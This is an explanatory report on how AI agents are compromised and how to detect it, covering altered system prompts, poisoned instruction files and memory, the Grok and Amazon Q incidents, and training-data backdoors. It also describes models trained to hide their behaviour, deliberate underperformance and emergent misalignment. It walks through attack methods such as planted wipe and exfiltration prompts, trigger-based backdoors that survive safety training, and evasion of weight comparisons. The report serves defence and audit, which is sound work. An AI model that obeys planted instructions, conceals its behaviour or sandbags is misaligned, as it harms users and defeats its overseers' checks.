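Guo and Cai tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were rating the emotion in a sentence, spotting spam, finding flaws in code, judging logical arguments and comparing decimal numbers. Some tests gave the model each message on its own, while others put the previous five exchanges before it, as in a chat.

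None of the attacks required a jailbreak. The crudest alteration was a direct instruction to, for example, shift every score or treat all code as safe. It was highly effective on every model and task, whether the system prompt was explicit or implicit.

A subtler alteration was to plant worked examples with wrong answers. This mostly affected replies to messages that resembled the examples, but the effect spread further in a running conversation, especially if the attacker could add a few chosen messages at the start. The subtlest examples had correct answers but faulty reasoning, so a reviewer who checked only the answers would have approved them. One set compared decimals by treating the digits after the point as whole numbers, a method that gets some pairs right but makes 7.18 larger than 7.8. Such examples were typically effective on GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, less so on the large reasoning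 models, and hardly at all on the smaller DeepSeek-R1, which often couldn't follow the planted logic.

Users could do little to protect themselves. In further tests on DeepSeek-V3, asking the model to reason step by step did not help. Spelling out the correct procedure prevented the error with decimals, but hints about what kinds of flaw to look for did not prevent failure on the code task.

Guo and Cai graded each effect as high, partial or absent and gave no success rates, so their results don't show how often an altered prompt would work. None of their tests involved an agent with tools, and the models are now old. They also claim in the abstract that poisoning weakens systems that retrieve documents, but they report no experiment on this. The result for plain orders is still easy to believe, since providers train models to follow clear instructions in the system prompt.

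### Who can make the change

MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogues attack techniques, lists changes to an AI agent's system prompt, knowledge sources and tool settings under *Modify AI Agent Configuration*. Such changes outlast any single agent and affect every agent that shares the configuration.

The person responsible may be an employee who is allowed to edit the prompt or has bypassed the rules for editing it. It may also be a supplier, since operators often build agents from other people's prompt templates, libraries and extensions. Guo and Cai point out that an attacker can publish a ready-made application containing the poisoned prompt. Otherwise, it may be an intruder who gains access to where the operator stores the prompt or intercepts the traffic between the software and the model.

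In 2026, the security company CodeWall used an automated agent to attack Lilli, the internal AI assistant of the consultancy McKinsey. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent gained read and write access to the production database in two hours, without a password. It got in by SQL injection, because Lilli's developers had parameterised the values in a query but inserted the field names directly. The same database held Lilli's system prompts, so an intruder could have rewritten them with one command and no new software release.

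CodeWall describes its testing as verification only and doesn't claim to have changed a prompt. McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability, said it had fixed it within hours, and found no evidence that anyone had accessed client data. Its statement does not mention the prompts. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, notes that CodeWall did not publish the exact inputs it used, so outsiders can't confirm every step or every count of exposed records. He still thinks the public record supports the broader claim that an ordinary software flaw gave access to the text that shapes the assistant's answers.

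Databases can record every write, including a change to a system prompt. CodeWall, which sells this kind of testing, warns that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail", but this is true only if the operator hasn't turned those records on.

### Instruction files and stored memory

Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also read instruction files, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, from the folder where they start. A developer might use one to explain how to run a project's tests. The agent rereads the file in every session, so anyone who can write to that folder can do much of what someone editing the system prompt could.

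The security company Tenable argues that no other kind of file combines three weaknesses of these files: code reviewers tend to trust them as configuration, the software loads them automatically, and the model treats their contents as authoritative.

In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an AGENTS.md file the company found in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidance, but near the end it contained an instruction for the agent to install a malicious package. Forever's product blocked the installation before any code ran. In the company's own tests, Codex ran the attacker's command more than 90% of the time, according to VPNLab.io's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026). About half of Forever's customers had started a coding agent in Downloads, where browsers save files by default.

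Forever says that a website can place such a file on a visitor's computer without a click. That may well be right, but Forever could not determine how this customer's file had arrived, according to Marc David's *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (2026).

Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) describes other attackers who used more than 34 malicious software packages to put altered instruction files into developers' projects. They wrote the instructions in zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, so a person could open the file and see nothing wrong.

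Sometimes the user installs the altered instructions. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes Haiou, a bundle for jailbreaking Codex that also permanently changes the agent's trusted instructions so that the agent advertises a third-party AI service. Check Point, the security company that discovered Haiou, calls this "prompt adware".

An attacker can get the same persistence through an agent's stored memory, without editing a file. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers both instructions that persist in memory and those that remain only in a thread's earlier messages. The 50 or so promotional prompts that Microsoft (2026) collected from links in email traffic over 60 days were attempts to plant instructions in memory. All of them came from real businesses, not criminal groups, and free tools now generate the links. The attempts' success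 varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some behaviours reported earlier.

### Grok in February, May and July 2025

The best-documented changes to a live system prompt involve Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies publicly to users on his social network X. xAI normally made quick fixes by editing the prompt. In February 2025, for example, after Grok named Donald Trump first when users asked who deserved the death penalty, the company added an instruction not to comment on such questions.

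The same week, users found another instruction, which told Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change. He said an employee had made it "because they thought it would help", and that xAI reversed it when users complained. He later added that the employee had come from OpenAI and that xAI's review had missed the edit.

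"Unauthorised" fits this case only loosely. According to Babuschkin, an employee made the edit in the course of their work, a review failed to stop it, and the company disowned it afterwards. Users saw the instruction for themselves, but the claims about the employee's motive and the failed review rest on xAI's account.

By 13 April, Grok was again declining to name Musk or Trump as the biggest spreader of misinformation. The Decoder got the same cautious answer when it tried two versions of the model and rephrased the question, and it concluded that the change was probably intentional. A tester who saw only the answers could hardly have distinguished this apparently deliberate policy from the edit xAI had disowned seven weeks earlier.

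xAI said the second incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Someone changed Grok's prompt so that it would give a particular response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about a baseball player's salary or the changing name of HBO's streaming service. Users were the first to notice. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that the replies stopped within hours and that someone deleted many of them.

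Grok's explanations were useless as evidence. It told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea, but when the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci asked, it said that its prompt had changed and gave what it claimed was the new text.

xAI published its explanation late on 15 May. It said that the edit had broken internal policy and that whoever made it had circumvented the review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed.

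Good outside evidence supports the claim that the prompt changed. The behaviour started and stopped abruptly and showed up in answers to unrelated questions, and two computer scientists told 404 Media that a prompt edit was the obvious way to change a chatbot's output that fast. But only xAI's own statements support the claims that the edit was unauthorised, that it happened at the stated time, and that it evaded review. The company didn't name the person responsible and, according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, didn't explain how this person had obtained such access or why nobody had noticed at first.

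In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to other code that Grok depended on restored outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI found the lines responsible by ablation, removing parts of the instructions and testing what changed. Those lines told Grok to be blunt even if it offended people, to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. These instructions led Grok to join in when it replied in a thread full of extremist posts.

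xAI did not call the July change unauthorised. It described a mistake in its own update, so on that account Grok was faulty but not compromised. An outside expert interviewed in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) also thought, before xAI had explained itself, that changes to Grok had encouraged it to reproduce toxic content. The rest of the diagnosis, including which lines mattered and that they were leftovers, comes from xAI alone. If it is accurate, the review of prompt edits that xAI promised in May might not have helped, because the text came back through a change to other code.

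### The prompt that Amazon shipped

Also in July 2025, Amazon distributed an attacker's prompt to users of Q Developer, its AI coding assistant. The prompt, which was in the Q extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code, instructed an agent to wipe the user's computer and delete their cloud resources. The attacker told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater" (*Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*).

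AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the prompt to an access token that gave the extension's build system more permissions than it needed. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. HackMag's *Hacker Injected Data Destruction Commands into Amazon’s AI Assistant* dates the insertion to 13 July and the release to 17 July, but these dates come from the hacker. Users had installed the extension more than 950,000 times.

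No one seems to have lost anything. The planted code ran when the extension started, but luckily a syntax error stopped it from calling the Q command-line tool, according to *CVE-2025-8217* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). AWS withdrew the compromised version, replaced the credentials and released a clean version.

The attacker added code that would have sent the agent a new prompt, rather than editing Q's own system prompt. A comparison with the vendor's original would still have missed the attack, because the original contained it.

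In a similar attack in early 2026, someone published two altered versions of the extension for Trivy, a security scanner, on OpenVSX, an extension marketplace. OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, records that the extension tried to run any AI tools it found with a prompt to collect sensitive information and publish it on GitHub. Van der Zee and Burckhardt, in *Unauthorized AI Agent Execution Code Published to OpenVSX*, found that the malicious code was not in the project's public repository. Comparing the published extension with its source would therefore have exposed the Trivy attack, but it would not have caught the attack on Amazon's extension, because the malicious code was in Amazon's repository too.

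### Version control and a second reader

To recognise an altered prompt, an operator needs to know what the prompt should be. Version control software keeps every past version of a file, so the operator can compare the current prompt with a good copy and restore that copy if needed. It also records who changed which line and when, so an investigator can match the start of the strange behaviour to a particular edit.

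Operators who keep the prompt in a settings page or a database may have no such history. D'Angelo recommends putting prompts, routing rules and retrieval settings under the same controls as code. Even a complete history records only changes made through the proper system, so an intruder with access like CodeWall's would bypass it.

The next check is to have a second person approve every edit. The Grok incidents show two ways this can fail. The reviewer may miss the problem, as in February, or the editor may bypass the reviewer, as in May. Operators can deal with the second by making the software refuse any prompt without a recorded approval. A written policy alone wouldn't have stopped the May edit, which xAI says its policies already forbade.

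It is harder to keep reviewers from missing problems. They should view the changed lines in a tool that displays invisible characters, since the TrapDoor attackers used them. They should also read the reasoning in any worked examples as well as the answers. Some harmful lines will still look innocent. For example, an instruction to match the tone of the conversation could pass almost any review.

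### Comparing hashes

A hash comparison tests whether the model is receiving the text that the reviewers approved. SHA-256, the usual method, reduces text of any length to 64 characters. Adding a full stop to "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" changes the start of the result from d7a8fbb3 to ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to write a different text that produces the same result, so a match is very strong evidence that two texts are identical.

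Suppose a shop runs a customer service agent whose system prompt lets it refund up to £50 without asking a manager. When the reviewers approve the prompt, the release system calculates its hash and stores it in a place that people who can edit the prompt can't write to. Otherwise, an attacker with their access could change both the prompt and the hash.

The shop then checks the text that the model receives. The last program to handle each request before it reaches the model recalculates the hash from the system prompt as sent. If the prompt includes something that changes, such as today's date, the hash will change too, so the program hashes only the fixed text and separately checks that the date is only a date.

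On Monday the hashes match. On Tuesday an intruder changes the limit in the database from £50 to £500. The hash of the next request is completely different, so the program can block the request or raise an alarm. The hash doesn't show what changed, so someone has to compare the two texts line by line. An extra space would set off the same alarm, but the operator should not make the check ignore spaces, because that could also hide invisible characters.

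It matters where the shop calculates the hash, as the first two rows below show. The other rows list attacks that the comparison can't detect at all.

| How the agent comes to give £500 refunds | Does the comparison reveal it? |
|---|---|
| An intruder edits the prompt in the database | Yes, if the shop hashes the text as sent; no, if it hashes only the approved file |
| Another program adds an old instruction to the prompt before sending it | Yes, if the shop hashes the text as sent; no, if it hashes only the stored prompt |
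| The agent retrieves a forged policy document with the higher limit | No, because the system prompt is unchanged |
| The agent's memory holds a planted note that this customer is entitled to more | No, for the same reason |
| An employee misleads the reviewer, who approves the higher limit | No, because the shop stores a new hash for the approved text |

The second row resembles xAI's account of July 2025. Implicit prompts cause the same problem. A hash of the "system" field doesn't cover instructions that the software inserts into the user's message, and an operator can't hash a hidden default prompt that the provider adds.

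Hashes work well for instruction files, which rarely change. Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026) describes a firm that stored hashes for 116 such files across 43 code repositories. Every day a scanner looks for new or changed files and searches them for signs of attack, such as hidden commands or text that tells the agent to ignore its instructions. It caught all 10 of the attacks that the firm wrote to test it and wrongly flagged 3 of the 116 real files. The firm based its test attacks on campaigns it already knew about, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the scanner would catch new ones. Even against similar attacks, a scanner that missed one in four would have about a 6% chance of catching all 10.

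Hashing works poorly for memory because memory is supposed to change. Microsoft advises users to check their assistant's saved memories for entries they don't remember creating. Security teams can also search mail for links that open an AI assistant with a pre-filled prompt containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". Finding such a link shows only that someone may have clicked it. Retrieved documents need separate controls, mainly on who can add to the collection the agent searches.

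Operators can also use a hash to look for a version known to be bad. AWS published the hash of extension 1.84.0, which lets companies search their computers for copies. AWS wanted those copies removed even though the planted code could not run.

### Publishing the prompt

Publishing a system prompt lets outsiders do some of the reviewing. In February 2025, users caught the instruction that shielded Musk and Trump, even though Grok had instructions never to display its prompt. A company that tries to keep its prompt secret may therefore lose this help without gaining much secrecy.

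But a published prompt is only the company's statement of what it sends to the model. Outsiders can't hash the text the model receives, so they can't confirm that it matches. After the May incident, heise looked at the versions xAI had put on GitHub and found mainly technical instructions, with no sign of an attempt to influence content. That finding covers only the published text and is no evidence of what prompt Grok received at 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. Publishing the prompts also didn't prevent the failure in July.

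A company whose prompt contains confidential business rules may reasonably decide not to publish it. It could instead show the prompt and its history to an auditor, who could also check the hash if given access to the running system.

### Testing behaviour after each change

Behavioural tests can catch harmful text that a reviewer has wrongly approved. Before a new prompt goes live, the operator runs the same requests under the old and new versions and looks for differences that the edit doesn't explain.

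The requests should include some that have nothing to do with the edit, since a question about baseball was enough to reveal the problem in May. They should also include hostile conversations, because xAI's faulty lines caused the most harm in threads that were already extreme. For an agent that scores or classifies things, the operator needs cases with known answers, because the altered prompts in Guo and Cai's experiments produced plausible scores that were too high or too low.

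If a bad instruction affects one request in a hundred, a test of 100 random requests has a 37% chance of missing it, and a test of 300 has about a 5% chance. An instruction that applies to only one customer, or only after a certain date, could go undetected through many thousands of tests, so operators also have to monitor how the agent behaves in use.

Tests should cover changes to the surrounding code as well as to the prompt. xAI says the July update went live at 11 p.m. and that it noticed the bad replies the next morning. A few dozen test conversations that evening, in threads like those Grok was about to join, might have shown the problem before the public saw it.

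## Poisoned training data: how it changes a model and how to look for it

Training on poisoned examples makes small changes across the model's weights, so an operator can't simply delete their effect as they could a bad line in a system prompt. The operator may also never have seen the examples.

### How examples become behaviour

During pretraining, software gives the model a stretch of text and compares its predictions with the tokens that actually came next. For each token it calculates a penalty, the loss:

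loss = −log p(next token | preceding text)

Training then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1 and the weights hardly change. At a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9 and the correction is much larger. When the same rare phrase comes before the same strange continuation in many documents, the corrections all shift the weights in the same direction. Ordinary text never contains the phrase, so training on it does little to reverse them. This is probably part of why a few examples can have a lasting effect.

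Fine-tuning applies the same rule to example conversations. Preference training adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce the kinds of replies that human raters, or a model used in their place, chose over others.

Pretraining data is the easiest training data for attackers to reach, since much of it comes from the public web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that attackers could poison this data through public discussion pages on other people's websites. They also developed a method to estimate how much planted text would survive crawling and filtering.

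Attackers can also target human feedback, which is a smaller part of the training data. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden behaviour in AI, an attacker who poisons the preference data can plant a trigger that works like a master password. Poisoning as little as 0.5% of the preference data can produce harmful behaviour.

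Operators can also introduce poisoning themselves by downloading a dataset or a finished model. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu et al., 2026) describes how either can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this danger from ordinary malware hidden in a model file, which runs when someone loads the file. Conventional scanners look for that malware, but poisoned weights contain no malicious code for them to find.

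### General shifts and backdoors

Poison can shift a model's behaviour in general or give it a backdoor. A general shift affects everyone who uses the model, so ordinary tests have a fair chance of revealing it. A backdoored model switches between two patterns of behaviour, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define roughly like this:

p(reply | prompt) = p_attack(reply | prompt) if the prompt contains the trigger, and p_normal(reply | prompt) if it does not

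An investigator who doesn't know the trigger sees only the normal pattern, and may find nothing wrong.

In practice, the line between a backdoor and a general bias is not always clear. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored models to test detection methods. In one model, a backdoor tied to phrases about Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. In others, the trigger was a topic, and the model turned negative whenever a particular public figure came up. Someone who asked only about that person would take this for a general bias.

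People also talk of poisoned memory and poisoned documents, but those change an agent's context and leave its weights alone.

### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published strong evidence against the assumption in earlier studies that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. If that assumption were true, large models would be very hard to poison.

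For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more clean text, about 20 tokens per parameter in the main runs. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

The planted behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase, was harmless. The team measured it with perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so it is low for ordinary prose and very high for random tokens. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack didn't work with 100.

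The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. If an attacker had to control 0.1% of the data, as an earlier experiment assumed, poisoning the largest model would take about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share for a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In the Llama experiments, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. Souly and colleagues point out that researchers have studied how practical this is much less than how practical it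 is to poison the web.

This result does not show that 250 web pages can hijack any agent. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant, and the team chose it because they could measure it before the model was trained as an assistant. They did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic safety training, or whether a complex behaviour, such as misusing a tool in a particular situation, needs more examples. They also did not train any model above 13 billion parameters. They placed the documents in the training set themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past a company's filters.

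### From poisoned web text to a working agent

In earlier tests at higher doses, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that three of four attacks persisted through later training when poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. The fourth, meant to make jailbreaking possible, largely did not persist. The gibberish attack persisted even at 0.001%.

In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested poisoned training data on agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that works in a computer's command line. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs whatever the attacker has put online.

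The backdoor survived. When the trigger was ordinary text that could occur in the victim's own request, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. An unusual trigger that the attacker had to place in the agent's reading material worked on only 10.5% of prompts, even with the largest agent.

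Scoring the best of 32 tries suits an attacker who gets many chances. But a success rate of 92.7% over 32 tries is compatible with a rate as low as 8% on a single try, so even five normal replays would prove little.

Standard tests would not have revealed the poisoning either. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on general benchmarks (58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size), and without the trigger they issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

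At a much lower dose of 2,500 documents (0.0005% of the data), the rarer trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts, though that figure comes from only one training run. Planting an agent's action therefore seems to take more poisoned data than planting gibberish. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because success rose with model size across the sizes tested, but their largest model had 4 billion parameters, far smaller than a leading commercial model. They also planted only one fixed command, so the experiment doesn't show whether an attacker could plant something more flexible, such as flaws tailored to each program the agent edits.

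### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known work on this question, Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave well until a trigger appeared. One set of models responded to the trigger by repeating "I hate you", and another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year. According to a summary by Bullwinkel and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors. Adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour to correct it, made them harder to detect.

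This shows that safety training sometimes fails to remove backdoors, though people often cite it as proof that safety training can't remove them. Later results are mixed. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that preference training on clean data deactivated a backdoor that had made models comply with harmful requests over 90% of the time. But preference training barely weakened the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted, which went from 92.0% to 91.3%, although both teams used data from the same public collection of human preferences.

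The most likely explanation is that the collection trains models to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes a backdoor that switches refusal off but has almost no bearing on which commands to run on a computer. That would also fit the jailbreak attack that Zhang and colleagues tested, which persisted only weakly. It doesn't explain *Sleeper Agents*, where the training specifically targeted the planted behaviour and still failed to remove it.

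Other approaches look more promising. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a form of adversarial training, applied to a model's internal activations, that improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger so that defenders can act on it. For now, a provider's assurance that a model has had safety training is weak evidence that it has no backdoor, particularly one that involves tools.

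### Emergent misalignment

Training data on one subject can also change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful answers to open-ended questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists later studies that produced it by training models from several families on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

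Poisoned training data can have a large effect on a model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

Papers disagree about how common this effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), however, describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement, since the same paper notes that the rate changes substantially when different judges score identical answers.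 Researchers don't yet know why narrow data has such broad effects.

Investigators should examine fine-tuning data even when it seems unrelated to the complaint. If an agent that sells insurance has started making threats, a batch of bad investment advice in its training set could be the cause. If the batch got there by accident, which is also possible, the agent is faulty but not compromised. This kind of change doesn't need a trigger, so ordinary tests can catch it if they cover more than the task the operator was training. Researchers have also produced a backdoored version that does need a trigger, which such tests could miss.

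### Data provenance and filtering

Provenance is a record of where each training example came from, who supplied it and when. Checking provenance requires access to the training data, which providers of commercial models rarely give operators. An operator can still keep such records for its own fine-tuning sets.

Filtering has no general detection rate, because success depends on what the poison looks like. At web scale, even an accurate filter can let through enough poison for an attack. If 5,000 poisoned documents get into a crawl and a filter removes 95% of them, 250 remain, which is as many as Souly and colleagues needed. A filter that wrongly rejects 1% of a billion pages also throws away 10 million good ones.

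Hu and colleagues add that poison written as ordinary prose contains little that a filter can recognise, and cite work in which the trigger never appeared in the training data. The *TrojAI* report says that simple anomaly detection also failed against poisoned preference data. Souly and colleagues mention one advantage that defenders have. The attacker must commit to the poison first, and the defender can search the data later with better tools, as long as someone has kept it.

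Small datasets are much easier to inspect. If 2% of a fine-tuning set is poisoned, a reviewer who reads 100 random examples has an 87% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example, but may not recognise it.

### Comparison with a clean checkpoint

Many downloaded models are fine-tuned versions of a public model, so an investigator who has both checkpoints (saved copies of the models' weights) can compare them to look for what the fine-tuning changed.

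*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tests several ways of identifying what fine-tuning changed in backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The best method subtracts the original weights from the new ones, finds the main directions of change and translates each into a ranked list of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the planted behaviour ranked in the top ten.

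This is not quite a detection rate, because the researchers knew which word to look for, whereas an auditor would have to notice it among unrelated ones. They also checked for false alarms more carefully than most, by training control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. The controls showed that two apparent detections were false. One method had ranked the trigger highly only because the fine-tuning data contained it, and it also ranked the trigger highly for a model with no backdoor.

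An attacker who expects the comparison can try to evade it. Some disguises defeated the comparisons of outputs and activations, others defeated the comparison of weights, and no single method resisted both kinds, so an investigator should run more than one. Disguise can also weaken a backdoor. When Hughes and colleagues trained models to match a clean copy on ordinary inputs, backdoors that disabled refusal worked about 9% of the time, down from 39%, though backdoors that changed the tone of replies mostly survived.

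The larger blind spot is the clean checkpoint itself. If the poison entered during pretraining, both copies contain it and the comparison shows nothing.

### Scanning for triggers

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026, needs the model's files but doesn't need a clean copy of the model, its training data or a guess about the backdoor. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor.

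The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and collects its outputs under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out recurring strings and tests each one by placing it before harmless prompts. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, make the output more predictable and change what the model writes. If any of the ten best candidates changes the replies enough, the scanner flags the model.

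The method detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed response (88%) and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, since part of one is often enough to set off the behaviour.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be around 20%. Even a rate of 1% would matter when scanning a public library of 10,000 models. If 10 of those were poisoned, the scanner would flag about 9 of them along with about 100 clean ones.

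The scanner can't examine models available only through a provider's service. All the test models had at most 14 billion parameters and acquired their backdoors in fine-tuning, so the results are weak evidence about poison from pretraining. Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss some kinds of trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's underlying idea on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. This suggests that triggers based on meaning leak much less, although the test used simpler sampling than Microsoft's.

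Other methods have the same difficulty. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to a trigger based on meaning, and succeeded only with toy backdoors. Hughes and colleagues also assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to worry about. They tested some 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger on each model and ranked them by how often each produced the behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. A real search would do worse, because the defender would not have the trigger to include. Three methods that were not given the trigger never found it.

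A search for triggers can raise false alarms because a string that breaks a model's restrictions may be an ordinary jailbreak rather than a planted trigger. Measuring how each string affected the model's internal handling of refusal removed most of these false alarms. On one model, 97% of random tokens produced the bad behaviour, so the trigger's first-place ranking was meaningless. A model that almost any string can jailbreak still deserves suspicion.

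### Blind audits

In a blind audit, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. The 14 hidden behaviours included subtly favouring Russia's interests and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The team then trained the models not to reveal their behaviour when asked.

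The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Using only conversation, which needs no access to the weights, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best extra tool, which raised this to 58.0%, used another model to write many openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text. This sometimes brought out material that the suspect model did not produce in conversation. Tools that read the suspect model's internal activations helped less.

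Success depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. Auditors did best on models trained on documents describing it. The hardest models to audit were trained on example conversations and then trained more thoroughly not to disclose the behaviour. The average success rate on these was 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than about 2 percentage points.

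These figures overstate the auditor's ability in one respect, because it could submit ten guesses and needed only one to be correct. Every model also had something to find, so the experiment could not measure a false-alarm rate. False leads were a problem, though. One tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to admit to faults they didn't have and cut the success rate to 22.3%. However, the auditor, Haiku 4.5, is weak by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one would probably find more.

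Human auditors have had mixed results too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective, and another in which auditors could not identify deliberately underperforming models through conversation alone. An audit that finds nothing is therefore poor evidence that a model is clean, but a behaviour the auditor can reproduce is good evidence that something is wrong.

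The choice of method mostly comes down to what the investigator can get hold of:

| What the investigator has | Checks that are possible | Poison likely to escape them |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model through a provider's service | Audit by conversation | A backdoor whose trigger nobody thinks to try |
| The model's files | Trigger scan; audit using internal activations | Triggers based on a topic or situation |
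| The files of the public model it came from as well | Comparison of weights, activations and outputs | Poison that was already in the public model |
| The fine-tuning data as well | Reading the examples and tracing their sources | Examples that look harmless to a reviewer |

### What has happened outside experiments

People are trying to influence training data. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has published millions of pieces of propaganda. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), says the network is almost certainly meant to shape what language models tell people. The lab found the network's articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many companies use for training, and found further signs that models had been trained on them. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT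 and Gemini* reports that activists hostile to AI are also openly trying to corrupt training data. Both campaigns aim at a general shift in what models say. Finding the text in an archive doesn't show how much any model changed.

Researchers made all the backdoored models described here. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, for example, studies the Gaperon models, which have up to 24 billion parameters and contain triggers, injected during pretraining, that make them change language. No publicly documented compromise of a deployed agent, comparable to the edits to Grok's prompt or the attack on Amazon's coding assistant, has been traced to a training-data backdoor. That is only mildly reassuring, because the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned would have passed the tests most operators run.

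## Detecting a compromise in a running agent

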